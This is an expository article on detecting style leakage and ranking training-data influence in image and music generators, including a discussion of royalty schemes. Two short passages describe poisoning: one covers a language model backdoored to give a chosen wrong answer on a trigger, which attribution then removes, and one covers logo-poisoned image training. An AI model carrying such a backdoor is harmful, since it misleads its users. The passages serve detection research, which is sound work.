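The three experts' ratings led to the same class in only 2 of the 135 comparisons. Two experts agreed in 75 comparisons, and the ratings led to three different classes in the other 58 (43%). If each expert's classes had been shuffled at random among the comparisons, all three would still have agreed on between one and five of them, so the two unanimous cases are not evidence that the experts shared a standard.

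Some of the disagreement may come from the method. The experts rated the real works largely from memory, so they may have had different paintings in mind. An expert who marks a narrow range for the real works also tends to get a larger shift for the same generated pictures. In their comments, the experts agreed on some details, for example that Midjourney exaggerates left–right symmetry and makes brushstrokes more prominent than in the originals, but without real relief.

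Software can still agree with experts on average. In *StyleDecoupler*, five experts rated 4,800 generated images, and the method's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with their ranking of overall quality, compared with 0.71 for an older measure. This agreement is useful for comparing generators, but if the five experts disagreed as much as the three in the Midjourney study, a score close to their combined view could be far from any one expert's opinion.

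Software and people often judge different things, so these studies don't give a simple answer about which judges style better. CSD was trained to recognize which pictures share an artist's name or a movement, while the twelve artists were asking whether a picture reflected their intentions. Software gives the same picture the same score every time, which people may not do, but it can still be consistently wrong about Chinese painting or confuse Venice as a subject with Canaletto's style.

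### Why a high score doesn't identify a source

A generator can match an artist's style very closely without having trained on any of that artist's work. Rout, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RB-Modulation*, do this with a single reference picture that the user supplies. At each step of removing noise, their program predicts the finished picture and compares its CSD descriptor with that of the reference. It then adjusts the unfinished picture to reduce the difference:

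difference = ‖Ψ(reference) − Ψ(predicted picture)‖²

Here Ψ is the style descriptor. The model's parameters never change. A user could upload a harbour scene that the painter finished yesterday, long after training ended, and get a picture that CSD scores as very close to it. The resemblance would depend on the uploaded painting, not on any of her work in the training data.

Something similar probably happened by accident in the ChatGPT study. After making pastiches of several artists' works, ChatGPT put a version of Grigorescu's *Măriuca* into a pastiche of a work by Patkowitsch. Since the researchers had uploaded *Măriuca*, the upload is a more likely source than the training data. A style score would have detected the resemblance but not its source.

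People can also mistake a resemblance for evidence of shared training images. Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers* mocks communist propaganda by showing young people as rebels and villains. ChatGPT and Gemini turned them into very similar patriotic drummers, without the irony. Dinu and colleagues inferred from the similarity that the two models had trained on the same images. But pioneers with drums are a common motif, and each model could have learned it from different pictures.

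Searching for the closest training image has the same weakness, as the false attribution rates in Dai and Gifford's removal experiments show. CSD also confuses Monet with Sisley and Loiseau, so even the artist it ranks first may be the wrong one. A low score doesn't rule out dependence either, as the dredger example showed.

A high score is good evidence that a picture is recognisably in an artist's style, at least to that software. Researchers would still have to remove the artist's works from the training data to find out whether the picture depends on them.

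## Testing for styles nobody asked for

Most tests of resemblance use prompts that name an artist. To find unprompted style leakage, researchers have to leave style out of the prompts and look for artists' styles in the resulting images. Generating these images is easy, but showing that a match came from a particular artist's work is much harder.

### The three stages of Art Arena

Art Arena, the test protocol in *The Silent Brush*, has three stages. In the first, the Entry Trials, the prompts credit a style explicitly, to test whether the model has stored traces of it.

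A negative result doesn't show that the style is absent. If the model learned the harbour painter's manner from postcards that don't mention her, it might not respond to her name but could still produce her style. Researchers would miss such cases if they tested for unprompted leakage only with artists who had passed the first stage.

The Motif Duels use controlled prompts to study how styles interact and form hybrids. If a prompt names both the harbour painter and a painter known for thick black outlines, the picture might look mostly like the work of one of them, or combine the harbour painter's grey light with the other's outlines. A fair comparison would test the names in both orders, in case the model gives more weight to the first, and use subjects that neither artist usually paints. Even a style that dominates every comparison could never appear unless a prompt asks for it.

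The Influence Ledger comes closest to measuring unprompted leakage. It ranks styles by how likely they are to reappear when the prompt mentions no style, which the paper calls "the Silent Brush". The paper presents the protocol as a way to audit leakage and to learn how training data shapes a model's outputs. The second aim is harder to achieve, because the ranking measures resemblance, which doesn't prove that the outputs depend on any artist's work.

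### A model's house style

A picture has some look even when the prompt doesn't specify one. Disley's *Spot the Pipeline* tested whether experienced users could recognise a tool's "house style", Disley's term for the visual tendencies that appear with little guidance. The participants came from online communities for ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows. They saw one picture at a time with its prompt and chose which of five tools had made it.

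The prompts were a portrait of a person, a cosy living room, a city street at night in the rain, a bowl of fruit on a table, and a small robot on a desk. Each tool made one picture per prompt, for a total of 25. The 15 people who finished the test were right 30.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing:

| Tool | Pictures correctly identified |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 48.0% |
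| Z-Image Turbo | 45.3% |
| SDXL base | 24.0% |
| JuggernautXL v9 | 22.7% |
| RealisticVision v5.1 | 12.0% |

The last three belong to the Stable Diffusion family, and participants often mistook one for another. They attributed RealisticVision's pictures to JuggernautXL 28% of the time, more than twice as often as they identified them correctly.

This is reasonable evidence that some tools have a recognisable default look, but the study was a small pilot. Each tool's result depends on only five pictures, so different seeds might have changed the order. Another 15 people started the test but didn't finish, and their partial answers were about as accurate as guessing. Accuracy also varied by subject, with portraits the easiest to identify and results for the fruit close to chance.

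Disley cautions that participants may have recognised flaws, image quality or how closely a picture followed the prompt, and suggests the broader term "output signature". A signature may therefore identify the tool that made a picture without indicating which artists' work the tool was trained on.

A generator's house style, or default look, can make leakage harder to identify. Suppose a generator gives most of its pictures soft golden light, and software keeps matching them to a painter who used similar light. The generator might have learned this from that painter, from thousands of sunset photographs, or from later training on pictures that users liked. Comparing it with a second generator that was not trained on the painter's work would not show which, because the second generator's default look may differ for unrelated reasons.

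### Characters that appear without their names

Copyrighted characters can also appear in pictures when the prompt doesn't name them. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) uses mostly generic prompts and descriptions to analyse the risks of generating such characters and ways to reduce those risks.

Characters are easier to test for than styles because they have specific, recognisable features. If a generator draws a small bear in a blue duffle coat and a red hat, most British viewers will recognise Paddington, and few pictures would combine those features by accident. A stylistic feature, such as a painter's low grey light, is much more likely to appear for unrelated reasons.

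Leaving out a name doesn't always make a result unprompted, though. The prompt "a bear from Peru in a blue duffle coat and a red hat" is practically a request for Paddington. If he appeared in response to "a small bear at a railway station", that would be much better evidence that the model produces him by default. Similarly, a prompt for cropped boats, grey light and an ochre band along the quay describes the harbour painter's style without naming her. A test for leakage has to exclude such descriptions as well as names.

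As the Spider-Man example showed, even a recognisable character doesn't prove that the model trained on the owner's own pictures.

### How a baseline can reverse a ranking

Suppose researchers generate pictures from prompts without any style words and use a detector, a program that decides whether a picture shows a particular artist's style. It finds artist A's style in 3.0% of the pictures and artist B's in 1.5%, so a ranking by frequency puts A first. The researchers then train another model in the same way, but without either artist's works, and repeat the test:

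| | Artist A | Artist B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with both artists' works | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Model trained with neither artist's works | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Excess | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

The order reverses. About 93% of the detections for A would have occurred even without the two artists' works, compared with 13% for B. For example, A might paint misty fields, as hundreds of other artists do, while B might fill the sky with small blue triangles. The detector finds A's style more often because more pictures happen to look like A's work.

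The second row is the baseline, which measures how often the detector reports each style even when the model hasn't trained on that artist's works. The excess over this baseline is a form of counterfactual influence, with the probability of a detection as the outcome. Because the second model lacks both artists' works, the comparison measures their combined effect. To attribute B's excess to B's works alone, the researchers would have to assume that A's works don't affect how often B's style appears, or train a third model that lacks only B's works.

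A small excess also takes many pictures to confirm. With 1,000 pictures from each model, A's excess would be the difference between 30 detections and 28. Its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, would be about 0.75 percentage points, far more than the excess of 0.2 points. B's excess of 1.3 points would have a standard error of about 0.4, so it would be hard to explain by chance. The researchers would need about 56,000 pictures from each model to distinguish A's excess from zero with similar methods.

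The excess also depends on how many real cases the detector misses. Let p be the detection rate in the model under test, f the false-alarm rate from the baseline, and s the share of pictures in the artist's style that the detector recognises. If false alarms are equally common in both models, the share of pictures that really show leakage is:

L = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector recognises 90% of pictures in A's style but only 50% of those in B's. The estimated leakage is then 0.2 / 87.2, or about 0.23% of pictures, for A and 1.3 / 49.8, or about 2.6%, for B. The gap between the artists is wider than the excess alone suggests, because the detector misses half the pictures in B's style. Researchers could estimate s from pictures that people familiar with the artist's work have confirmed are in the right style.

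### Why false alarms favour some artists

Real style software also treats artists unequally. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested the style descriptor CSD on 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists. For each artist, Frochte calculated:

gap = w − c

Here w is the median similarity across pairs of the artist's works. To find c, Frochte calculated the median similarity between the artist's works and those of each other artist, then took the highest. If the gap is negative, the artist's works are typically more similar to another artist's than to one another.

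The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Pairs of works by Eugène Delacroix had a median similarity of 0.372, while pairs of one Delacroix and one Francisco Goya had a median of 0.455. Goya was also the closest other artist for Gustave Doré and Albert Aublet. In CSD's measurements, Goya's works are very similar to one another, with a median of 0.780, and are close to the works of several artists whose own work varies more.

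Goya could therefore be a real example of artist A. If a generator often makes dark, dramatic pictures in a broadly Romantic manner, a ranking based on raw CSD scores might place Goya too high and Delacroix too low. This is an inference, because Frochte compared only real artworks.

The evidence is stronger for the overall problem than for most individual artists. When Frochte repeatedly drew new random samples from each artist's works, between 16 and 28 artists had negative gaps each time. But only two of the 23, Delacroix and the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, had gaps clearly below zero. Many artists had only about 20 works in the collection, so their results are uncertain.

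A correction called CSLS adjusts each similarity for how crowded the surrounding area is, so that artists in dense clusters no longer match so many others. When Frochte compared each work with an artist's whole set of works, as people often do with CSD, the correction reduced the number of artists with negative gaps from 15 to 4. For those 4, three other networks produced the same kind of confusion, so switching networks may not solve the problem.

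A corrected score still needs a baseline, because the correction can make scores for Goya and Delacroix more comparable but doesn't measure how often either style would appear if the model had never been trained on that artist's work.

### Prompts whose subject suggests an artist

A prompt may suggest an artist through its subject alone. If someone asks for ballet dancers in a rehearsal room, the result may look like a work by Edgar Degas, who painted that subject many times. Ferrara and colleagues point out that nothing in a diffusion model's training explicitly separates content from style. The model could therefore learn to associate rehearsal rooms with pastel colours and off-centre compositions.

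Detectors can also confuse subject with style. A detector might report Degas because a picture shows dancers, even if it has none of his colour or composition. Researchers can check this by running the detector on photographs of dancers and on other artists' paintings of dancers. If it reports Degas for many of those too, it is probably responding to the subject.

If a prompt asks only for dancers and the picture really is in Degas's style, that counts as unprompted leakage, even though he often painted dancers. But the same style in a picture of a car park would be better evidence that it had spread beyond his usual subjects. A test without dancers would miss the pictures where his style is most likely to appear, so researchers should include both kinds of subject and report the results separately.

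The mix of subjects in the prompts can also change how artists rank. Suppose the harbour painter's style has an excess of 4 points on harbour prompts and 0.1 points on everything else, while another artist's style has an excess of 0.3 points on every subject. If 10% of the prompts are for harbours, her average is 0.49 points and she ranks first. If only 1% are, her average falls to 0.14 and the other artist ranks first, although neither the model nor its training data has changed. An estimate of how often ordinary users would see a style therefore needs prompts with the same mix of subjects as those users' requests.

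### Styles shared by a whole movement

Many of the artists that CSD confused in Frochte's tests belong to the same tradition. Isaac Levitan's works were closest to those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter, and Raphael's to those of Andrea Mantegna. Frochte paired each of the 23 artists with a known art-historical neighbour, but some pairs are less convincing than others, such as the American illustrator Maxfield Parrish and the Japanese printmaker Kitagawa Utamaro. A separate database covered 19 of the pairs, and for 12 of those it listed a shared movement or style, or a documented link of influence or teaching.

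When a generator makes a misty Russian forest without any style words in the prompt, a detector may report Shishkin although the picture shows only what he and Levitan have in common. Researchers could distinguish a shared style from an individual one by training three models, one on the full collection, one without Shishkin, and one without any Russian landscape painters. In an invented result, the detector reports Shishkin at these rates:

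| Training data | Pictures that the detector labels "Shishkin" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0% |
| Everything except Shishkin's works | 2.9% |
| Everything except Russian landscape painters | 0.5% |

Removing Shishkin's work lowers the rate by 0.1 points, while removing the whole group's work lowers it by 2.5. These results would be good evidence that the group's shared style had leaked, but very weak evidence that Shishkin's own style had. They would not, however, show that the model learned nothing from him.

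Researchers could also look for traits that only one member of the group has. If the harbour painter shares her grey light with the other painters on her coast but only she paints an ochre band, they should count ochre bands. The band would probably appear much less often than the grey light, but each appearance would be better evidence about her in particular.

### Testing for leakage from one artist

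To show that the harbour painter's style had leaked, researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with all her works and one with none. They would also have to remove reproductions of her canvases on posters, postcards and other people's websites from the second model's training data. They would then run both models with the same seeds and the same large set of prompts, fixed in advance, that don't name or describe any style. A detector, or judges who don't know which model made each picture, would count how many pictures show her traits.

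One pair of models isn't enough, because training twice on the same data can give different results. If three models trained with her works produced her traits in 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.6% of pictures, and three trained without them did so in 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.3%, chance differences in training would be unlikely to explain the gap. If the two sets of results overlapped, the researchers would have to train more models or accept that they had not found an effect.

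They should also remove 200 paintings by unrelated artists and see whether the rate for her style falls as much. If it does, the cause may be a general change in the model's images. If only removing her own works lowers the rate, the evidence that they were the source is much stronger.

With a chat-based generator, the researchers should start a new conversation for every picture so that motifs don't carry over from earlier requests. Such carryover may have occurred in the ChatGPT study by Dinu and colleagues. If the service rewrites prompts, the researchers also need to see the rewritten version, because it may contain style words that the user never typed.

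Retraining a large generator this many times would be very expensive, and the cheaper options have drawbacks. For example, the photograph-only model built by Ren and colleagues was trained on almost no paintings, so using it as the baseline would credit the harbour painter with much of what the tested model learned from other painters.

Another option is to run the detector for artists who began exhibiting only after developers had collected the training data. The model can't have trained on their work, so any matches must have another cause. If the detector's rates for these artists ranged from 0.1% to 3% of pictures, a 3% rate for an artist in the training data would be unremarkable. This would be an easy way to catch exaggerated claims, but the false-alarm rate differs between artists, so each artist being tested would still need their own baseline.

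Researchers could also add a known style to the training data. *Silent Branding Attack* describes models that were trained on images with logos inserted and then generated those logos when the prompt didn't mention them. To test a style similarly, researchers could commission a few hundred unpublished paintings in a deliberately unusual style, add them to one model's training data and leave them out of another's. They would know which paintings had introduced the style, and could vary the number of paintings to see how many it took for the style to appear unprompted. The result would apply best to equally unusual styles. It would also overstate the risk from ordinary training if the paintings made up a much larger share of the data than one artist's work normally does.

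## How to read a ranking of influence

A ranking of influence orders works or artists, usually by attribution score, resemblance or how often a style appears. The order is often the least informative part, though people tend to quote it. If the harbour painter comes third, a reader doesn't know how large her influence was, or whether she would come third again if developers retrained the model.

### Somebody always comes first

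A ranking of artists by influence always has a first place, even when the scores are pure noise. Suppose a generator trained on 1,000 artists makes a picture that depends on none of them individually, so every artist's true influence is zero. The measured scores will still vary by chance. If their standard deviation is 0.004, the top-ranked artist will typically score about 0.013 despite having no influence on the picture.

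Readers need an effect size alongside a rank, such as a fall in a style score from 0.90 to 0.88 when researchers remove the artist's works. They also need a comparison with removing randomly chosen units, because removing almost anything and retraining changes a picture a little.

The removal tests by Serrà and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. On ArtBench, the 2024 unlearning method did no better than chance in their comparison with random removals. Yet after they removed the images it ranked highest, the regenerated pictures' similarity to the originals was on average 3.6% below a reference median, a gap larger than the 1.8-point margin of error. The average was probably below the median because a few pictures change a lot whichever images are missing. For mirrored unlearning, average similarity was 16.8% below the median, and the pictures usually changed more than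 after random removals.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter. With enough training runs, researchers could show that an artist's influence is 0.0001 rather than zero, but nobody would see the difference in the picture.

### One picture or many

The training images that rank highest for one generated picture mostly differ from those that rank highest for another. Serrà and colleagues compared the top 2% of training images for different generated pictures, or 1,000 images per list on ArtBench. Two random lists of that length would share about 20 images. The lists from mirrored unlearning shared about 30 on average, and those from D-TRAK about 26.

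The 2024 unlearning method's lists shared almost 400 training images. Since that method did no better than chance in the removal test, it was probably detecting something about those images, such as how easily any change to the model disturbs them. A method whose list hardly changes from picture to picture may not be measuring influence.

Averaging over many pictures can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the harbour painter's works have an influence of 0.5 on one picture in 100 and none on the rest, while another artist's works have an influence of 0.01 on every picture. Her average is 0.005 and the other artist's is 0.01, so she ranks lower overall, even though she ranks far higher on the one picture her works influence. Both rankings are correct, but someone who sees only the average would miss the pictures that depend on her most.

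### Three orders for the same artists

Resemblance, influence and unprompted frequency can each put a different artist first. In this invented example, the first two columns of numbers describe one generated picture, and the last describes many pictures made without any style words in the prompt:

| | Resemblance to the picture | Influence on the picture | Unprompted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
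| Artist F, who paints much like her neighbours | 0.82 | 0.001 | 1.0% |
| Artist G, the only one to have painted a rare dredger | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.1% |
| Artist H, who uses a common golden light | 0.55 | 0.010 | 3.0% |

F's work looks most like the picture, but her neighbours' work could replace hers. The picture shows G's dredger in a different style. H's light appears most often, perhaps for reasons unrelated to H. All nine numbers could be accurate, and no column can be worked out from the others.

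Two rankings of influence can also disagree when both are exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a program that labels pictures of clothing and is simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly. Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The order also depended on whether the researchers measured the program's error on a picture or its raw score for the right label. Ranking examples by the effect of one more training step on each gave an order that had almost no correlation with the one from influence functions, which assume that the program fully readjusts after a tiny change in an example's weight.

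Li and colleagues distinguish this from estimation error, where two methods estimate the same quantity and at least one gets it wrong. The distinction matters in practice. They trained a language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that didn't match the question. When they measured influence on the model's answers, the methods found the wrong-answer examples fairly well, scoring 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When they measured influence on the explanations instead, the scores for finding the same examples fell to 0.11–0.13.

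For image generators, the disagreement is largest between methods that work in different ways. Serrà and colleagues report how much of their top 2% of ArtBench images two methods shared on average, where chance would give 2%:

| Methods compared | Shared images |
|---|---|
| D-TRAK and Diffusion Attribution Score | 60.7% |
| D-TRAK and mirrored unlearning | 36.0% |
| Resemblance by CLIP and by DINO | 28.2% |
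| Resemblance by CLIP and mirrored unlearning | 19.9% |
| Resemblance by CLIP and D-TRAK | 13.6% |

Every pair of lists overlaps more than chance would predict, but about 86% of the images that D-TRAK ranks highest are missing from CLIP's list.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found similar evidence for text, comparing 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on how similar two texts are in meaning. Methods of the same type looked more consistent in a second test, which checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. But that test is weak evidence of agreement because it fits a separate rule for each output, and the rule may run in either direction. Two methods that rank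 documents in exactly opposite orders would also pass.

Combining several rankings does not reliably help either. When Serrà and colleagues combined seven methods, the combination did better in their removal test than mirrored unlearning alone on captioned photographs (0.80 compared with 0.76) but worse on CIFAR-10 (0.83 compared with 0.90).

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A ranking is more credible if its publishers chose the method before seeing the results, or if they also report the results from other methods.

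### Would another training run give the same order?

Suppose two artists have average influence scores of 0.021 and 0.020, and each score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the two vary independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of:

√(0.004² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.0057

The average gap is 0.001, or 0.18 of that standard deviation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the order reverses in about 43% of reruns, so a single run is little better than chance for deciding who comes first.

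Both averages are about five standard deviations above zero, which is good evidence that both artists had some influence, so only their order is in doubt. If the second artist's average were 0.010, the order would reverse in about 3% of reruns. Averaging 100 runs for each artist would also help, since the averages of 0.021 and 0.020 would then come out in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the two scores vary independently, which they may not. If they mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9, a single rerun would reverse the order about 29% of the time.

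*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how large this variation can be by training an image classifier 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, chance differences in training produced 3.43 times as much variance in the results as changing which half the classifier was trained on. On two text tasks the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, perhaps because those models had already been trained on other text and started each run from the same point.

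The first ratio suggests how hard it is to measure one image's influence by retraining. If the effects of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images simply added up, and were similar in size but varied in direction, one image's effect would be about 1/200 of the standard deviation between runs. Distinguishing that effect from chance would take hundreds of thousands of training runs.

Noise also makes good rankings look bad. When researchers check a ranking by retraining R times on each subset of the data, Vary and colleagues show that:

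measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the ratio of noise to real effect. If λ is 3.43, a perfect method would show a correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with five. Some of the low scores that attribution methods get are therefore due to noise in the test. These figures come from a classifier, and the random removals by Serrà and colleagues suggest that image generators may be less noisy.

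Earlier researchers often blamed the methods. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with the results of retraining image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Even in the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

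Basu and colleagues tested two images on ImageNet, and the correlation was below 0.15 for both. But when they trained the model a little longer without removing anything, its error on one of those images fell by 0.679. They note that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million. The ImageNet result therefore shows that the estimates and the retraining disagreed, but not which was wrong. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the earlier experiments and how researchers validate influence functions.

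*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) starts from the randomness of training and describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy." It defines a training example's influence as how much the range of models that repeated training can produce changes when the example is left out.

Ranking examples by how much they change the whole range of predictions, rather than the average, can put a different example first. In a small experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted neural networks to points on a graph. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and this second point ranked first by change in the whole range.

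Similarly, an artist's average influence could be zero even though removing her works changes every result. Suppose every model trained with her works gives a picture a style score of 0.5, while half of the models trained without them give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average score is 0.5 with or without her works.

*MAGIC* (2025) estimates how one particular trained model would have differed with different training data. If researchers keep every random choice in training the same, only the data can change the result. This ranking of influence suits a dispute about one published picture, but it might not hold for the next version of the generator.

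Some rankings are more stable than others. *f-INE* (2025) finds that influence scores were inconsistent between runs with different random choices, and proposes a statistical test that accounts for this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples behind particular mechanisms inside language models, reports highly consistent rankings.

The choice of unit can also make a ranking a little more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. The four methods it tested had stability scores between 0.70 and 0.85 when they ranked individual training tasks, and between 0.72 and 0.91 when they ranked groups of tasks with the same origin. A stable ranking can still be wrong, however. The paper points out that two methods can each give the same order every time and still disagree with each other.

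### The top ten and the most influential ten

It is natural to assume that the ten highest-ranked artists are the ten whose joint removal would change a picture most. That is true if the artists' effects simply add up, but they may not. In this invented example, P and Q have the highest individual influence, while R and S share a style that nobody else has:

| Artists removed | Fall in the style score |
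|---|---|
| P alone | 0.03 |
| Q alone | 0.02 |
| R alone, or S alone | 0.01 |
| P and Q together | 0.05 |
| R and S together | 0.40 |

P and Q rank highest individually, but R and S are by far the more influential pair. R and S each rank lower individually because either can largely replace the other.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this can happen even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. They call it amplification. For c identical copies of a data point, they show that:

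effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Leverage (h) measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted line towards itself. If two copies each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Adding their individual effects would predict only twice the effect.

Removing the two highest-ranked points together can also change the result less than removing one of them alone, because their effects partly offset each other. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation.

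A better way to find an influential group is to remove the top unit, recalculate the scores of the rest, and repeat. In tests by Hu and colleagues on three data sets, groups found this way were more influential on average than groups taken from the top of a single list. The method can still miss clusters of similar units. In the example, it would remove P first and could not reverse that choice. Checking every possible group would take far too much computation.

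Individual scores can also mislead when someone uses them to choose what to keep in a training set. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on the highest-scoring examples did worse than networks trained on randomly chosen ones, because the selection left out entire categories of image. By the same logic, the 50 highest-scoring artists might include many painters of one kind and lack styles that the generator needs.

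### Questions to ask of a published ranking

Suppose a company announces that the harbour painter is the third most influential of the 2,000 artists in its training data. Five questions would help her decide what that means.

- Which unit did the company rank? If it added up the scores of each artist's images, her 200 canvases at 0.001 each would give her 0.2, while an artist with 10 canvases at 0.01 each would get 0.1. If it ranked artists by their average canvas, the order would reverse. She should also ask whether it counted posters and other reproductions of her work.

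- Which outcome did it measure? A score for one picture, an average over a million users' pictures and a test with her name in every prompt could put her in very different places. So could measuring changes in pixels instead of style.

- What was the baseline? For influence, the company should report what happens when it removes as many works by randomly chosen artists. For resemblance, it should say how high other painters of the same coast score. For unprompted frequency, it needs a model trained without her work.

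- How uncertain is her place? The company should say how much the scores vary between training runs and between repeated calculations by the same method. If it can't separate the artists between 3rd and 12th place, it should report that range instead of an exact rank.

- Did anyone remove the highest-ranked artists together and retrain? *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* includes a test of this kind on a language model. Some of the training examples had taught the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and it did so 80.9% of the time. After the removal of the top 10% of examples, as ranked by the best method, this fell to about 5%, with little change in the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

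If removing the top ten artists changes the pictures much more than removing ten random artists, the top ten matter as a group. The harbour painter might still contribute nothing to that result. The company could check by removing only the other nine. If the pictures change just as much, also removing her work made no difference, and the group's result is no evidence that she deserves third place.

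## Influence measures in licensing and copyright disputes

The parties to a licence can base payments on any influence measure they both accept, but in a lawsuit the same measure is irrelevant unless it proves something the law requires. Much of the work on basing payments on influence is in music, where collecting societies already divide licence income among thousands of writers.

### Sweden's licence for AI music

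In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM announced what it called the world's first licensing agreement with a company that generates music with AI. Desmarais (2025) reported that the company, a Stockholm start-up called Songfox, would use technology called Sureel to trace its outputs back to human works.

STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to hire an approved attribution provider, which must report which recordings influenced the generated music and how much. STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from generated music among the works that influenced it, if attribution is reliable enough. Otherwise, STIM considers how the AI service used the works in training.

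The launch statement, CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, describes the attribution technology as neutral and says that it makes revenues auditable in real time. STIM itself is more cautious. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and at first asks licensees for monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. The licence is therefore a test of whether influence-based payment works.

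Sureel's neutrality has also become harder to assume since Warner Music Group (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company. According to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI to Strengthen Artist* (2026), Sureel will continue to operate as an independent platform. But Warner owns record labels and a music publisher, so it could gain if Sureel gave higher scores to Warner's catalogue. Other rightsholders therefore have good reason to want an outside audit, although this doesn't show that the scores are biased.

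### Turning scores into payments

Sony's researchers explain more about their method in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the idea of unlearning a generated output to music. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator’s Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) says they tested it on a generator trained on 115,000 tracks.

Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) points out that Sony's method scores individual tracks, and that converting these scores into percentages for each artist, such as the 30% Beatles and 10% Queen suggested in press reports, would take much more work. Attributing one generated track took about five hours on eight high-end processors, or roughly $250 of rented computing. Methods that used the model's internals also produced very different results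 from methods that only compared recordings.

The conversion into money can matter as much as the ranking. In this invented example, a generated song earns €100, and two attribution methods put three works in the same order:

| Work | Score, method 1 | Payment | Score, method 2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | €50 | 90 | €90 |
| B | 3 | €30 | 6 | €6 |
| C | 2 | €20 | 4 | €4 |

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real influence scores are precise enough to base payments on. They fine-tuned an audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then made 22 more versions that each left out one catalogue. They treated the change in how well the model handled 200 generated pieces when a catalogue was left out as that catalogue's true contribution.

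EK-FAC and D-TRAK predicted the order of these contributions about equally well, but the scale of their scores differed by a factor of about 1,000. This difference would matter a great deal if payments were a set amount per point, but not if STIM or anyone else divided a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, because a common factor cancels out. Rescaling the scores wouldn't correct every error, since for six of the 22 artists under EK-FAC, and three under D-TRAK, higher scores tended to go with smaller true contributions.

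Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on such scores. In their model, an artist receives:

payment = f + r × a × R

Here f is a fixed fee, r is the royalty rate, a is the measured attribution score and R is the company's revenue. They recommend this rate, kept between 0 and 1:

r = I / α, where I = Cov(a, a*) / Var(a)

The quantity I is how much the true contribution, a*, rises on average when the score rises by one, and α is the artist's dislike of unpredictable income. The typical catalogue in the audio test had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05, which makes I about 0.048 (0.05 / 1.05) if the noise is random. With α at 2, the royalty rate would be 2.4%, compared with 50% for perfect scores.

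Under either method, at most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second test, on melodies and harmonies, none of 100 artists had scores that precise. The scores may be somewhat better than these results suggest, because chance differences between training runs also affect the "true" contributions. Those contributions are also leave-one-out measurements, so an artist whose style is shared by others in the training set would receive little even if the scores were perfect.

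Better measurement might not be enough to lead to royalties. The recommended rate depends on somebody wanting payments to reflect contributions. In the basic version of the model, a company that cares only about profit pays a fixed fee however precise the scores are, because with royalties it would have to compensate artists for the added risk.

### Works that would earn from every output

Some works may get high influence scores whatever a user generates. Han, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), using four music generators, each trained further on 30,000 ten-second clips. They split each clip's score for a generated piece into three parts: its average over all pieces, the extra it gets for a group of similar pieces, and the remainder, which is specific to that piece.

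Suppose clip X scores 5, 6 and 4 for three generated pieces, while clip Y scores 0, 6 and 0. Both would earn the same for the second piece, and X would also earn from the other two. But X's score for the second piece is only 1 above its average of 5, while Y's is 4 above its average of 2.

The part common to all outputs accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the generator and the attribution method. Chance would give about 0.2%. Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips that scored highest on this common part and retrained the models. The retrained models handled the generated pieces worse on average than models retrained after random removals, so the common part isn't simply an error.

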